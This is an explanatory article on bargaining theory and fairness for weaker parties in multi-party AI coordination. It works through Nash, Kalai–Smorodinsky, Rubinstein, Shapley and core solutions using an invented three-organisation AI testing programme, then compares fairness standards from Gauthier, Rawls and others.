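# Bargaining power and fairness for smaller participants in multi-party AI coordination

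## What is bargaining power, and who counts as a smaller participant?

Bargaining power is a party's ability to get favourable terms in a negotiation. It matters when several parties would all gain from an agreement but could agree in many different ways, because they then have to settle how much each one gains. Economists have studied this problem since the nineteenth century, mostly in trade, wages and politics. It now also arises with artificial intelligence (AI), where software negotiates for people and where companies and governments negotiate over the technology. Smaller participants often get the worst terms, but "smaller" has several meanings here, and a party's ordinary size is only a rough guide to whether it counts as smaller.

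### The basic terms

Harsanyi's *Bargaining* defines bargaining as negotiation between two or more parties about the terms of possible cooperation. Muthoo's *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000) explains it through the sale of a house. Aruna owns the house and will not sell for less than £50,000, while Mohan will pay up to £70,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, so they share an interest in making a deal, but every extra pound on the price goes from Mohan to Aruna.

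A party's **fallback**, which theorists call the disagreement point, is what it gets if there is no agreement. Aruna's fallback is a house that she values at £50,000, and Mohan's is the money he has not spent. The **surplus** is what an agreement produces beyond the sum of the fallbacks, in this case £20,000. The situation itself does not determine how they will divide it. Schelling (1956) explained why in *An Essay on Bargaining*. At any price inside the range, at least one side would have conceded more to save the deal, and the other side knows it.

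Muthoo measures bargaining power by the share of the surplus that a party obtains. Even if two parties split the surplus equally, the one with the better fallback ends up with more, because each gets the value of what it could have had without a deal plus its share of the surplus. So a party can do badly because it had a poor fallback, because it got a small share of the surplus, or both.

Parties care about more than money, so the theory uses **utility**, a number attached to each outcome that is higher the more a party prefers it. Utility also applies to gambles. In *The Bargaining Problem*, the paper on which most later theory builds, Nash (1950) gives the example of a Mr Smith who will receive a Buick or a Cadillac on the toss of a coin. His utility for that prospect is halfway between his utilities for the two cars. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are with temperature,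 and Nash puts the zero at the outcome where the parties do not cooperate. Because each party's unit is arbitrary, ten units for Aruna are not comparable with ten for Mohan, and we cannot tell from utility numbers alone which of them gained more.

Assuming **transferable utility** gets around this. The assumption is that the parties can measure their gains in one currency, usually money, and transfer them to each other one to one. Nash thought money a fair approximation when its value to each party rises roughly linearly over the amounts at stake. That seems reasonable for two large firms negotiating a small contract. It is much less reasonable when one party is poor, because the first million may rescue its budget while the tenth may change very little.

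An agreement is **Pareto optimal** if no other available agreement would make one party better off without making another worse off. This tests only for waste, so a sale at £50,001 passes as well as a sale at £60,000. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) has a starker example, in which one outcome gives two players 15 and 10 and another gives them 1 and 11. Both outcomes are Pareto optimal, even though moving from the second outcome to the first would make one player gain 14 units and the other lose only one.

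Once there are three or more parties, some of them may act together without the rest. A **coalition** is any group of parties that does so, and the grand coalition is the group of everybody. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, sets out the usual way of describing such a situation, which is to write down what each possible coalition could obtain for its own members. In the special case of **pure bargaining**, only an agreement of everybody produces a surplus, so that each party has a veto. Imai, in *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, uses the term in this sense. (Schelling uses it for something else, the kind of haggling in which each side goes mainly by its guess about what the other will accept.)

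### Five sources of weakness

A party can be weak for at least five reasons. They often occur together, but a cure for one may do nothing for another.

The most familiar source of weak bargaining power is a poor fallback. Muthoo separates two cases that people often lump together as "alternatives". Suppose Aruna values her house at £50,000 and Mohan values it at £70,000, but house prices may jump while they are still talking and end their chance of a deal. She would then gain £3,000 by selling to someone else, and he would gain £7,000 by buying another house. Neither will accept a smaller gain now, so the price has to lie between £53,000 and £63,000. If her fallback were worth £8,000 instead, she would refuse any price below £58,000, and the range would narrow to between £58,000 and £63,000.

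An offer that Aruna can accept whenever she likes works differently. If she and Mohan would have settled on £60,000 anyway, a rival bid of £59,000 doesn't help her, because Mohan knows she would never leave him to accept it. A rival bid of £65,000 forces him to match it. Muthoo calls this the outside option principle. A weaker party that gradually improves an alternative of this kind may therefore gain nothing until the alternative beats the deal already on offer. The benefits a party enjoys during the talks also matter. If Aruna likes living in the house, she is in less of a hurry to sell it.

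A party may also have little that the others need. In an example from Manea (2017), a firm's profit depends on how many workers it hires, and workers earn nothing without the firm. Everyone needs the firm, but how much the others need a particular worker depends on how much profit would fall if that worker left. If the last person hired adds almost nothing, the others lose little when a worker leaves. This is separate from the fallback. An engineer with three other job offers has an excellent fallback but may add little to this firm, while a colleague with no other prospects may be the only person who can run the machines.

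Impatience and fear of failure also reduce bargaining power. If Aruna and Mohan are equally impatient, Muthoo expects them to settle at about £60,000. If Mohan desperately needs a home and Aruna is in no hurry, Muthoo expects a price of about £69,000, because Mohan might rather pay that today than £51,000 tomorrow. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) proposes a model in which each side chooses how tough to be, and being tougher always raises the risk that the talks collapse. In this model, the more risk-averse side gets the smaller share.

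Imai describes a three-party example in which everyone's fallback is zero. One party values each extra unit of money as much as the last, and the other two value each extra unit less than the one before. A standard solution gives the first party half the money and the others a quarter each. Since the fallbacks are identical, they cannot explain that gap.

Muthoo applies the point about impatience to trade talks. He argues that a poor country is more eager to sign than a rich one, so the rich country gets better terms and the gap between them widens. He derives this from the principle and offers no trade data, so it is only a plausible prediction.

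A party that is strong in every other way can still be weak if it has few votes or no right to make proposals. Serrano describes three players who divide a prize worth 1 by majority rule. Any two of them can take the prize, and a player alone gets nothing. Whatever division the three agree on, some pair can do better by dropping it, which may leave the third player with nothing. The right to propose matters separately. Muthoo counts making offers, rather than answering them, among the sources of power, and Serrano observes that a fixed order of moves typically favours whoever moves first. A unanimity rule protects a party from being outvoted, but if that party can only accept or reject proposals, others still decide what the options are.

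Finally, a party may have a less informed or less skilled negotiator. Nash deliberately excluded this possibility by assuming that bargainers are equally skilled and fully know each other's preferences. Real bargainers differ in skill and lack that full knowledge. Muthoo holds that the better-informed side generally does better, but he also shows how a gap in information can hurt both sides. If Mohan cannot tell a sound house from a bad one, he will offer a price that allows for the risk of a bad one. Aruna, whose house is sound, may turn it down, and they miss a sale that would have suited them both. Skill is a separate factor, because a party with a good fallback and plenty to offer can still be represented by someone who argues its case badly.

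### Why a small party can be strong

Schelling disliked the phrase "bargaining power" because it suggests that the advantage goes to the strong, the rich or the clever. He argued that these qualities are often a disadvantage. A government that cannot collect its taxes may receive aid that others would refuse to give if it could collect them. In an industry with a few sellers, the small firms may leave the large one to act as price leader, a role that is not always profitable. Schelling does not try to count how often weakness helps, but his examples show that the bigger party does not always win.

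A small participant can have a lot of bargaining power, most simply because it controls something indispensable. In Manea's example, a single firm may face a hundred workers, but their numbers give them no bargaining power if they can produce nothing without the firm. A country of a few million people would be in much the same position as the firm if it were home to the only supplier of a machine that every chip factory in the world needs.

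Votes can have the same effect. In a parliament of 100 seats where three parties hold 49, 48 and 3, any two parties make a majority, so the party with three seats is as useful a partner as either of the others. Muthoo mentions hung parliaments as a typical bargaining situation because the party with the most votes still has to reach an agreement with another party.

This kind of strength lasts only as long as others need what the party offers. A second supplier may appear, or the two big parties may decide to work with each other instead. So "smaller participant" is best understood as describing a party's position in a particular negotiation. The term can refer to a party that has a poor fallback, has little that others need, is impatient or afraid of failure, has few votes or no right to propose, or has a worse negotiator, so it is worth asking which is meant.

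### Three settings

One setting is ordinary negotiation in which AI agents act for people and firms. An AI agent here is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task for somebody with some independence. The agent's skill is especially important in this setting. A buyer with plenty of money and no deadline may still get a poor price because the seller's agent is more capable. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports, from more than 5,000 games, that more capable agents increase the joint gain and also extract more from weaker counterparts. Stastny and colleagues describe another difficulty. Two companies may train their negotiating systems separately, each with its own idea of a fair division, and deploy them without consulting each other. These systems can fail to agree even when a deal would benefit both companies.

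Another setting is agreements about AI between the developers that build it and the states that regulate it, buy it or merely live with its effects. They might negotiate over who tests new systems, who hears about accidents, or who gets access to computing power. These talks can involve many parties. Muthoo notes that international trade talks may involve 190 nations, and that parties to such talks may form coalitions to strengthen their bargaining position. Votes, the right to make proposals and being needed for a deal all matter a good deal here. The fallback also matters, because a country without an AI industry still faces the risks of systems built elsewhere if the talks fail. Transferable utility is a strained assumption here, since a government cannot easily put a price on its security and accept that amount in cash.

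In the third, more abstract setting, two agents with different values cannot communicate, perhaps because they are too far apart or do not exist at the same time. Each can still reason about what the other is likely to do. Both might do better by their own values if each gave some weight to what the other cares about. Nobody can make an offer or wait the other side out, so impatience and the right to propose no longer matter. What an agent could achieve alone and what it could do for the other's values still matter. The agents also have to arrive at the same compromise without discussing it. Stastny and colleagues study a related problem, in which agents trained separately do meet, and found that agents trained on different principles of fair division had trouble cooperating. Without contact, the agents could not even notice the mismatch, and an agent with little to offer would depend heavily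 on which principle the other thought was obvious.

### An example with three organisations

In an invented example, three organisations, A, B and C, can set up a shared programme for testing AI systems. A might be a large developer with its own testing staff, B a medium-sized one, and C a small public institute that has skilled testers but no systems to test. If all three take part, the programme is worth 100. Each can also work alone, and any two can work together. All values are in money, which the organisations can transfer to one another.

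| Who takes part | Worth | Surplus over the members' fallbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 40 | 0 |
| B alone | 20 | 0 |
| C alone | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 80 | 20 |
| A and C | 50 | 10 |
| B and C | 30 | 10 |
| A, B and C | 100 | 40 |

The three fallbacks add up to 60, so a full agreement creates a surplus of 40. C is the smaller participant in two respects. Its fallback is zero, and the others need it less than they need each other, since the surplus drops by 20 if C stays out and by 30 if either A or B does. C still has some bargaining power, because its absence would halve the surplus.

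How weak C is depends on the rules. If nothing can happen without all three, what the pairs could produce is irrelevant, so this is pure bargaining and C can veto the whole surplus of 40. If any pair may go ahead, A and B can fall back on the 80 they produce together. If two votes out of three can bind everybody, C may end up in a programme whose terms it opposed. The table also leaves out impatience and skill. Its numbers would be the same if C's funding were due to run out in the spring, or if C sent a less capable AI agent to the talks.

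## What share does bargaining theory predict for the weaker party?

In the three-organisation example, C has a fallback of zero and adds less to the joint programme than A or B does. Theorists predict C's share using rules called solutions, each of which turns a description of the situation into a division, or sometimes a range of divisions. Their predictions for C range from nothing to 20 out of the programme's 100. The solutions differ mainly in which facts about the parties affect the result, so a party's prospects depend on what kind of weakness it has.

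### Nash: equal gains over the fallbacks

The **Nash bargaining solution** is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. For three parties, this product is (uA − dA) × (uB − dB) × (uC − dC), where u is what a party gets and d is its fallback. If utility is transferable, the product is largest when all the gains are equal. The surplus in the example is 40, so each organisation gains 13.3, which leaves A with 53.3, B with 33.3 and C with 13.3. A gets four times as much as C only because its fallback is higher. The result doesn't depend on what any two of them could produce together.

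Nash derived the product from a few conditions on a bargain between two parties. They never settle on an agreement that both could improve on. If their positions are symmetric, they gain the same amount, which Nash took to express equal bargaining skill. Removing agreements they would not have chosen does not change their choice, a condition now known as independence. Nash also relied on the units of utility being arbitrary, so multiplying one party's utilities by ten must not change the agreement.

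The proof starts with the agreement that has the largest product, and rescales both parties' utilities so that this agreement gives each of them 1. No available agreement can then give them more than 2 in total, because some lottery between such an agreement and the first one would have a product above 1. All the available agreements therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which the total never exceeds 2, and the first two conditions select the agreement in that set that gives each party 1. This agreement is still available when the extra ones are removed, so by independence it is also the solution to the original problem.

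These conditions don't explain why a strong party would accept an equal division of the gains. The risk of a breakdown explains it better. Suppose two parties with fallbacks of zero are about to split 100 into 90 and 10. The second party would accept a breakdown risk of up to 9% to get 11 instead of 10, while the first would accept only about 1% to get 91 instead of 90. The party with the smaller share can therefore push harder until the shares are equal. Rasmusen uses the same intuition in his model of toughness, where the party with the bigger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less incentive to be tough.

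*Two-Person Cooperative Games*, a 1950 RAND paper, derives Nash's solution both from axioms and from a model of how the players negotiate. In the model, both players state their demands at the same time. They get what they asked for if the demands are compatible, and their fallbacks if not. Almost any division of the surplus can be stable in this game, because a player who asks for more loses the deal. Nash therefore made the players slightly unsure which demands were compatible. As that uncertainty shrinks, the stable outcomes approach the agreement with the largest product of the players' gains. Duman and Trockel trace the "Nash program" to this pair of derivations. Research in this program looks for a negotiation process that leads to each solution derived from axioms.

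The 1950 theory assumes that neither party can affect the other's well-being without its consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) drops this assumption and extends the theory to threats, which can change each party's fallback.

The outcome also depends heavily on whether the parties can pay each other. In an example from Nash, Bill and Jack barter without money. In the agreement with the largest product of gains, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, but we can't conclude that Bill gained more, because the units are arbitrary. If the numbers were pounds and the two could also pay each other, they would give each object to whoever valued it most, for a total gain of £18, and Bill would pay Jack enough to leave each of them £9 better off. Jack does much better with money because Bill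 can compensate him for giving up things that Bill values highly.

### Risk aversion lowers a party's share

Nash's rule gives a smaller share to a party that values its first units of money far more than later ones, as poor parties often do. Suppose two parties with fallbacks of zero divide a pie of size 1. The first is risk-neutral, so its utility equals its share x. The second is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of its share, so a quarter of the pie gives it half the utility of the whole. The product of their utilities, x√(1 − x), is largest when x is two thirds, which leaves the second party one third of the pie.

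The risk of a breakdown explains this result too. At an even split of 100, the risk-neutral party would accept about a 2% risk of breakdown to get one more unit, while the cautious party would accept only about 1%. The cautious party concedes until both would accept the same risk for one more unit, which happens when the risk-neutral party gets two thirds and the cautious party gets one third. The same calculation produces the division in Imai's three-party example, where one party got half the money and the others got a quarter each.

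In the example of the three organisations, suppose A and B are risk-neutral but C's utility is the square root of the money it receives. This might happen if C has to cover its rent before it can do anything else. The surplus of 40 then splits into 16 for A, 16 for B and 8 for C. C gets 8 instead of 13.3, although its fallback and contribution have not changed.

### Unequal weights and where they come from

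The Nash solution treats the parties as equally good bargainers. The weighted version allows for differences by raising each party's gain to a power, its weight, before multiplying the gains together. With transferable utility, each party's share of the surplus is proportional to its weight. If A, B and C have weights of 3, 2 and 1, the surplus of 40 splits into 20, 13.3 and 6.7. A ends up with 60, B with 33.3 and C with 6.7, which is half of what C would get with equal weights.

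A low weight makes a party's fallback more important to it. If C has a sixth of the total weight and finds a way to earn 9 on its own, its payoff rises by 7.5. With equal weights it would rise by only 6. An improved fallback is entirely C's own, but it also shrinks the surplus, and C bears only its own share of that loss. (This applies to what C gets if the talks fail. As the outside option principle implies, a rival offer that C could accept at any time may not help it at all.)

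Without the condition that parties in mirror-image positions gain the same amount, Nash's other conditions allow any positive weights, so the weights have to come from somewhere else. One possible source is a model of the talks in which delay hurts some parties more than others. The standard one comes from Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1. The other player can accept the proposal, or reject it and make the next one. In one version, each player has a discount factor δ that measures its patience. A discount factor of 0.95 means that a share in the next round is worth 95% of the same share now.

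Let x be the share player 1 gets when it makes the first proposal, and y the share player 2 gets when it does. Player 1 only has to offer player 2 what waiting would be worth to it, so 1 − x = δ2y. By the same reasoning, 1 − y = δ1x. Putting the two together gives

x = (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2).

If player 1 has a discount factor of 0.95 and player 2 has one of 0.80, player 1 gets 0.83 of the pie and player 2 gets 0.17. They agree in the first round, but what each would lose by waiting still determines the terms. If player 2 proposes first instead, its share rises only to 0.21. In this case, proposing first helps the weaker party much less than becoming more patient would.

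When the players are equally patient, going first is the only advantage. With discount factors of 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53% of the pie. In a version of Rasmusen's model where toughness causes delay instead of breakdown, evenly matched players split the pie in half but lose some time before they agree.

If the players can reply almost instantly, going first no longer helps, and with the same difference in patience the shares in Rubinstein's model settle at about 0.81 and 0.19. The weighted Nash solution gives the same shares if those numbers are used as the weights. So in this model a weight measures one party's patience relative to the other's. *Bargaining and markets* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1990) develops the approach of modelling time explicitly and applies bargaining theory to markets where people trade in pairs.

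The predicted split depends heavily on how delay hurts the parties. Rubinstein also considered players who pay a fixed cost for every round. If the first proposer has the lower cost, it gets the whole pie, however small the difference. If it has the higher cost, it gets only the other side's cost per round. With a pie of 100 and costs of 1 and 2, the party that pays 2 gets nothing if it responds first and 1 if it proposes first. A small institute that pays lawyers by the month could be close to this position. An institute whose gains merely arrive later is closer to the version with discount factors, where a small disadvantage reduces its share only slightly.

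Rubinstein's calculations are for two players, so they don't show how differences in patience could justify weights of 3:2:1 for A, B and C. Analysts might instead set the weights by population or financial contribution, or estimate them from earlier agreements. Estimates from earlier agreements can easily become circular. If we infer that C's weight is one sixth from the fact that it received 6.7, the weight doesn't explain why C received that amount.

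The problem is more serious for agents who can't communicate. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) applies bargaining theory to cases in which each agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. These agents exchange no offers, so their bargaining weights can't depend on what each would lose by waiting for a reply. They would need some other basis for the weights, and each would have to expect the others to choose the same basis.

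### When a party can use only part of the gains

A party's capacity to benefit can also limit what it gets. Suppose a large developer and a small institute divide 100 units of computing power, both have fallbacks of zero, and the institute has only enough staff to use 40 units. Without that limit, the Nash solution would be 50 each. With it, the product of their gains is largest when the institute gets the 40 units it can use and the developer gets the other 60.

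Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, used four axioms to derive a different rule for two parties. Each party's maximum is the most it could gain if the other got only its fallback, which here is 100 for the developer and 40 for the institute. The rule gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum and makes that fraction as large as possible. Here the fraction is 100/140, or about 71%, so the developer gets 71.4 and the institute gets 28.6.

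The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the institute less than half even if it could use more than half. If the institute could use up to 60 units, it would get only 37.5. The Nash solution would give each side 50, just as if there were no limit.

A low maximum does not always have this effect. Suppose the institute could use all 100 units, but we measured its utility at 0.4 per unit. Its maximum would again be 40, but both solutions would give it 50 units of computing power. On a graph of the two utilities, the available agreements would form a triangle. *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* describes triangular problems as the simplest kind, and both rules give each party half of its maximum in them. The institute loses out under Kalai–Smorodinsky when it reaches its limit while there is still plenty left for the developer.

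The argument for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is that a party should not end up worse off when its opportunities improve. Suppose a developer and an institute can choose between three agreements, or lotteries over them. These give the developer and the institute utilities of 0 and 100, 70 and 70, or 100 and 0. The Nash solution gives each party 70. A new method then makes it possible to give the developer 100 and the institute 65. For any developer utility above 0, the institute can now get more than before. But the Nash solution moves to the new agreement, and the institute falls from 70 to 65. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, both parties rise from 70 to about 74.

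Monotonicity rules out this kind of loss. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* explains that no standard solution can satisfy both monotonicity and Nash's independence condition. Among standard solutions, only Nash's satisfies independence and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's satisfies monotonicity. A smaller participant does better under Nash if it can use only a limited amount, and better under Kalai–Smorodinsky if progress would otherwise shift the terms against it. Kalai–Smorodinsky also gives slightly more to the risk-averse party with square-root utility, which gets 38% of the pie instead of the third it gets under Nash.

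Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's both use utility scales with arbitrary units, so neither can reflect a view that a unit matters more to the institute than to the developer. Anyone who holds that view, perhaps because they think the result unfair, has to add a way of comparing the two parties' utilities. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, contrasts both rules with solutions that treat the numbers as having a concrete meaning, such as willingness to pay.

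### Shapley: payment for what a party adds

These calculations all leave out what pairs could produce, even though A and B can make 80 without C. The **Shapley value** includes every possible group by giving each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 40 | 50 | 10 |
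| B, A, C | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Average | 55 | 35 | 10 |

C gets 10, compared with 13.3 under Nash. C's lower payoff comes entirely from what the pairs can produce on their own, because the two solutions would agree if no pair could produce more than the sum of its members' fallbacks. A and B create a surplus of 20 together, twice as much as either creates with C.

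The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For every group that doesn't include the party, we multiply what the party would add to it by s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, where s is the size of the group and n is the total number of parties, and then add up the results. The multiplier is the proportion of orders in which exactly that group joins before the party. C adds 10 to A alone and 10 to B alone, each with a multiplier of one sixth, and 20 to the pair, with a multiplier of one third, for a total of 10.

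Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* describes his aim as an axiomatic definition of the expected payoff in a cooperative game. According to *The Shapley Value* by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, the Shapley value is the only way of dividing the full amount that meets three conditions. Parties that contribute equally get the same payoff. A party that adds nothing to any group gets nothing. When two separate games are combined, each party's payoff is the sum of its payoffs in the two. The same formula also follows from requiring that equal contributors get equal payoffs, that the parties divide the full amount, and that a party's payoff depends only on what it adds to each group.

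Under the Shapley value, a party can gain from a partnership it never forms. Suppose A and C could produce 70 as a pair, up from 50, while the other figures stay the same. C's value rises from 10 to 13.3 and A's rises from 55 to 58.3, while B's falls from 35 to 28.3. The Nash solution does not change.

### The core: what nobody can improve on by leaving

The Shapley value is an average, so it doesn't show whether some of the parties would rather leave. The **core** is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on by leaving. In the example, A must get at least 40 and B at least 20. A and B together must get at least 80, A and C at least 50, and B and C at least 30.

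If A and B together must get at least 80, C can't get more than 20. C isn't guaranteed anything, because it produces nothing alone. If A gets 60, B gets 40 and C gets nothing, C can't offer either of them a better deal. A and C would produce only 50 together, and A already has 60. B and C would produce only 30, and B already has 40. The agreement is therefore stable, even though C adds 20 to the total.

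| Solution | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 53.3 | 33.3 | 13.3 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, extended to three parties | 53.3 | 33.3 | 13.3 |
| Nash with weights 3:2:1 | 60 | 33.3 | 6.7 |
| Shapley value | 55 | 35 | 10 |
| Core | 40 to 70 | 20 to 50 | 0 to 20 |

Kalai–Smorodinsky matches Nash here because the most each organisation could take is the whole surplus of 40. All the single divisions in the table lie inside the core, so the possibility of a walkout doesn't help us choose between them. C's range also depends on the rules. If each organisation had a veto, so that no pair could go ahead alone, only the individual fallbacks would count, and C could get anything from 0 to 40. In other situations the core is empty, as when Serrano's three players divide a prize by majority rule.

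### Predictions and recommendations

Theorists have often used the same formula both to predict what parties will agree and to recommend what they should agree. Nash wrote that his solution should consist of "rational expectations of gain", but he also called the agreements it selects "fair bargains". The solution is most plausible as a prediction when the parties roughly meet his assumptions that they are equally skilled and know each other's preferences. As a recommendation, it needs a separate defence. Two negotiators may reasonably ignore options they would never have chosen, but an arbitrator might think those options show how much each side is giving up.

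Kalai and Smorodinsky say their axioms describe how players behave, though people could also adopt the equal-fraction rule simply because they like it. Rubinstein's model makes the most definite prediction. It specifies who makes offers when and how much each player loses by waiting, and it predicts the terms from these. An experimenter can change either condition and see whether the terms change as the formula implies, and if they don't, the model is wrong about those bargainers.

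The core supports a narrower prediction, that a division outside it is unlikely to last if groups can leave freely and make binding agreements. The core doesn't identify which stable division the parties will reach, so C can't infer that it will get 10 just because 10 is in the middle of its range.

The Shapley value is harder to classify. The joining orders in the table are a way of calculating an average, and real parties don't usually join one at a time and collect what they add. If the three organisations adopted the value as a rule for sharing the proceeds, it would be a recommendation they had accepted. *The Nash Solution and the Utility of Bargaining* (Roth, 1978) instead interprets the Shapley value and the Nash solution as measures of what taking part in the game is worth to a player. This depends on the player's attitude to strategic risk, roughly the uncertainty about how the bargaining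 with the others will turn out. For a player who is neutral towards this risk, the measure is the Shapley value when side payments are possible and the Nash solution when they are not. On this interpretation, if C is risk-neutral in this sense, taking part is worth 10 to it before the talks begin. If C dislikes this risk, it might accept less than 10 to give up its place.

If all three organisations must agree and are about equally patient and skilled, 13.3 is a reasonable first estimate of what C will receive. C should expect less if A and B can go ahead without it and C's funding runs out in the spring.

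## When is an unequal agreement unfair?

Suppose C's funding does run out in the spring, and C settles for 6.7 of the programme's 100. C accepted the terms and is better off than it would have been alone. Philosophers and economists still disagree about whether C has a legitimate complaint, mostly because they compare its share with different things.

### Five standards for C's share

The least demanding standard is that every party should do better than its fallback. A share of 6.7 meets this standard, but so would a share of 1. The standard rules out forcing a party to accept a loss, but it doesn't help three organisations choose between the divisions they are discussing, because each would already refuse to end up worse off.

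Under a standard of equal gains, C should get 13.3. The full surplus of 40 exists only if all three take part, so arguably nobody has a special claim to it. But if A and B can go ahead as a pair, they can produce 20 of that surplus without C, and they may object to sharing that 20 with C.

Rewarding parties for their contributions addresses that complaint by giving C its Shapley value of 10. But C's contribution would fall if a second institute with equally good testers joined the programme, even if C's testers worked just as hard as before.

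David Gauthier proposed a standard of equal relative concession in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Each party starts from the most it could claim, and its concession is the fraction of its possible gain that it gives up. Gauthier wanted the largest such fraction to be as small as possible. When the parties are dividing money, this means they all concede the same fraction. If each organisation could claim the whole surplus of 40, C would get 13.3, as in the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

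But Gauthier didn't let a party claim gains that the others could produce without it, since the others would rather leave that party out. That limits C's claim to 20, while A and B can claim 30 each. The claims add up to 80 and the surplus is 40, so each party gives up half of its claim. C gets 10, and the division is the same as the Shapley value in this example.

The last standard gives priority to the worst off. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that inequalities in a society's basic institutions should work to the greatest benefit of its least advantaged members. He didn't intend this as a rule for single contracts, so applying it to C stretches his view. If every organisation has a veto, C can get at most 30 without becoming better off than B, which leaves 40 for A and 30 for B. If A and B can leave together, C can get at most 20. In both cases A gains nothing and has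 no particular reason to take part. Because C is an institute and not a person, priority to the worst off might favour B if C's staff are comfortable and B's customers are poor.

| Standard | What C should get |
|---|---|
| Gain over the fallback | Anything above 0 |
| Reward for contribution | 10 |
| Equal relative concession, with limited claims | 10 |
| Equal gains | 13.3 |
| Priority to the worst off, if A and B can go ahead alone | 20 |
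| Priority to the worst off, if each party has a veto | 30 |

C's 6.7 meets only the weakest of these standards. The others would give C more, though the amounts differ, and most of them take the fallbacks as given.

### Should a strong fallback count at all?

In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955), the Cambridge philosopher R. B. Braithwaite tried to settle a moral question with bargaining theory. In his example, Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the jazz trumpet. They live in adjoining flats with thin walls, and both are free to play only during the same hour each evening. Each would most like to play alone, and would next prefer to let the other play alone. Matthew's last choice is silence, while Luke's is both of them playing at once.

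Braithwaite concluded that Matthew should play on 26 evenings for every 17 that Luke plays. Matthew gets more because he can stand the noise better, so failing to agree would hurt him less. Rawls objected that sharing according to "threat advantage" isn't a conception of justice. He thought bargaining theory could produce a fair result only from a morally acceptable starting point, which the theory can't supply.

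This objection also applies to equal gains, since 40 of the 53.3 that A gets is its fallback. C may have no complaint if A built up that fallback by training its own testers, but it has a better case if A hired away C's best people. Gauthier accepted part of this point. He didn't let a party bring to the bargain any advantage it had gained by making others worse off.

### How a party can gain and still be wronged

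An agreement normally helps to justify its terms because the parties chose them. That justification is weaker if one party had few options because the other had removed them, didn't know what it was choosing, or had no part in setting the rules. It is also weaker if the agreement leaves somebody outside it worse off. In each case, somebody may have a legitimate complaint even if everyone who signs gains.

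Suppose C could have earned 15 alone until A persuaded its main funder to withdraw. With fallbacks of 40, 20 and 15, the surplus would have been 25, and equal gains would have given C 23.3. With its fallback reduced to zero, C gets 13.3. C still gains by signing, but it gets less than the 15 it could have earned alone if A hadn't interfered. A is 5 better off because of what it did to C, and dividing the surplus equally doesn't correct this.

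Missing information can have a similar effect. If A knows that the programme is worth 100 but tells C that it is worth 85, C will think that an equal share of the surplus is 8.3 and may accept it. C still gains, but it would have held out for more if A had told the truth. Withholding information is not always wrong. For example, few people think a buyer has to reveal the highest price they would pay. The case against A is stronger because it misled C about the value they were dividing, and it would be stronger still if A had hidden a risk that C was taking on.

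A party may also have had no say in the rules. Suppose A and B decide that any two members can bind the third, and only then invite C to join. C may accept because staying out would be worse. One test of the rule is whether each organisation would have agreed to it without knowing which of the three it would be. Majority rule might pass because it makes deadlock less likely, but a rule that gave A two votes because A wrote the rules probably wouldn't.

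An agreement can also harm someone outside it. In an example from Treutlein, three players get 5, 5 and 15 when each pursues its own goals. The first two can switch to a goal they share, which gives them 8 each but leaves the third with 5. They gain 6 in total, while the third player loses 10. Whether they wrong the third player depends on whether it was entitled to what it lost. A café owner who loses customers when two neighbouring offices move away has no claim against them, but would have one if they agreed to dump their rubbish at the café's door.

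The usual reply is that refusing unfair deals can leave the weak worse off. If A was free to ignore C, it seems odd to blame A more for making a deal that benefits C. Alan Wertheimer discussed this puzzle in *Exploitation* (1996) and called the idea behind it the nonworseness claim.

In the three-party example, the reply is a good argument only against a minimum above 20. Suppose a regulator requires that C get at least 13.3. A and B would still include C, because they would keep 86.7 between them and could produce only 80 as a pair. If the regulator required 25, they would keep only 75 and would do better without C, so C would get nothing. A real regulator, however, might not know where the limit was.

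The reply is also weaker if A caused C's poor fallback. A was free to ignore C, but that doesn't mean it was free to drive away C's funder. If parties could always keep the gains from such tactics, they would have a reason to repeat them.

### How unequal shares become normal

People often ask for what someone in their position usually gets, rather than working out a fair division each time they negotiate. O'Connor's *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?* describes models of how such habits form. Members of a large population meet in pairs and play Nash's demand game, in which incompatible demands leave both with a low payoff. Over time, the demands that do well become more common.

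Equal division has a big advantage in a population where everybody looks alike. Suppose people divide 100, and some always ask for 60 while others always ask for 40. Two people who ask for 60 get nothing, and two who ask for 40 leave 20 unclaimed. The population settles when a third of its members ask for 60, and everyone then gets 40 on average. If everyone asked for 50, they would all get 50.

This advantage disappears once people can see which group the other person belongs to. If members of one group always ask for 60 when they meet members of a second group, who always ask for 40, their demands never conflict and nothing is wasted. A member of the second group who asks for 50 gets nothing, so the convention is stable even though nobody in that group would have chosen it. The visible difference between the groups can be irrelevant to what they are dividing.

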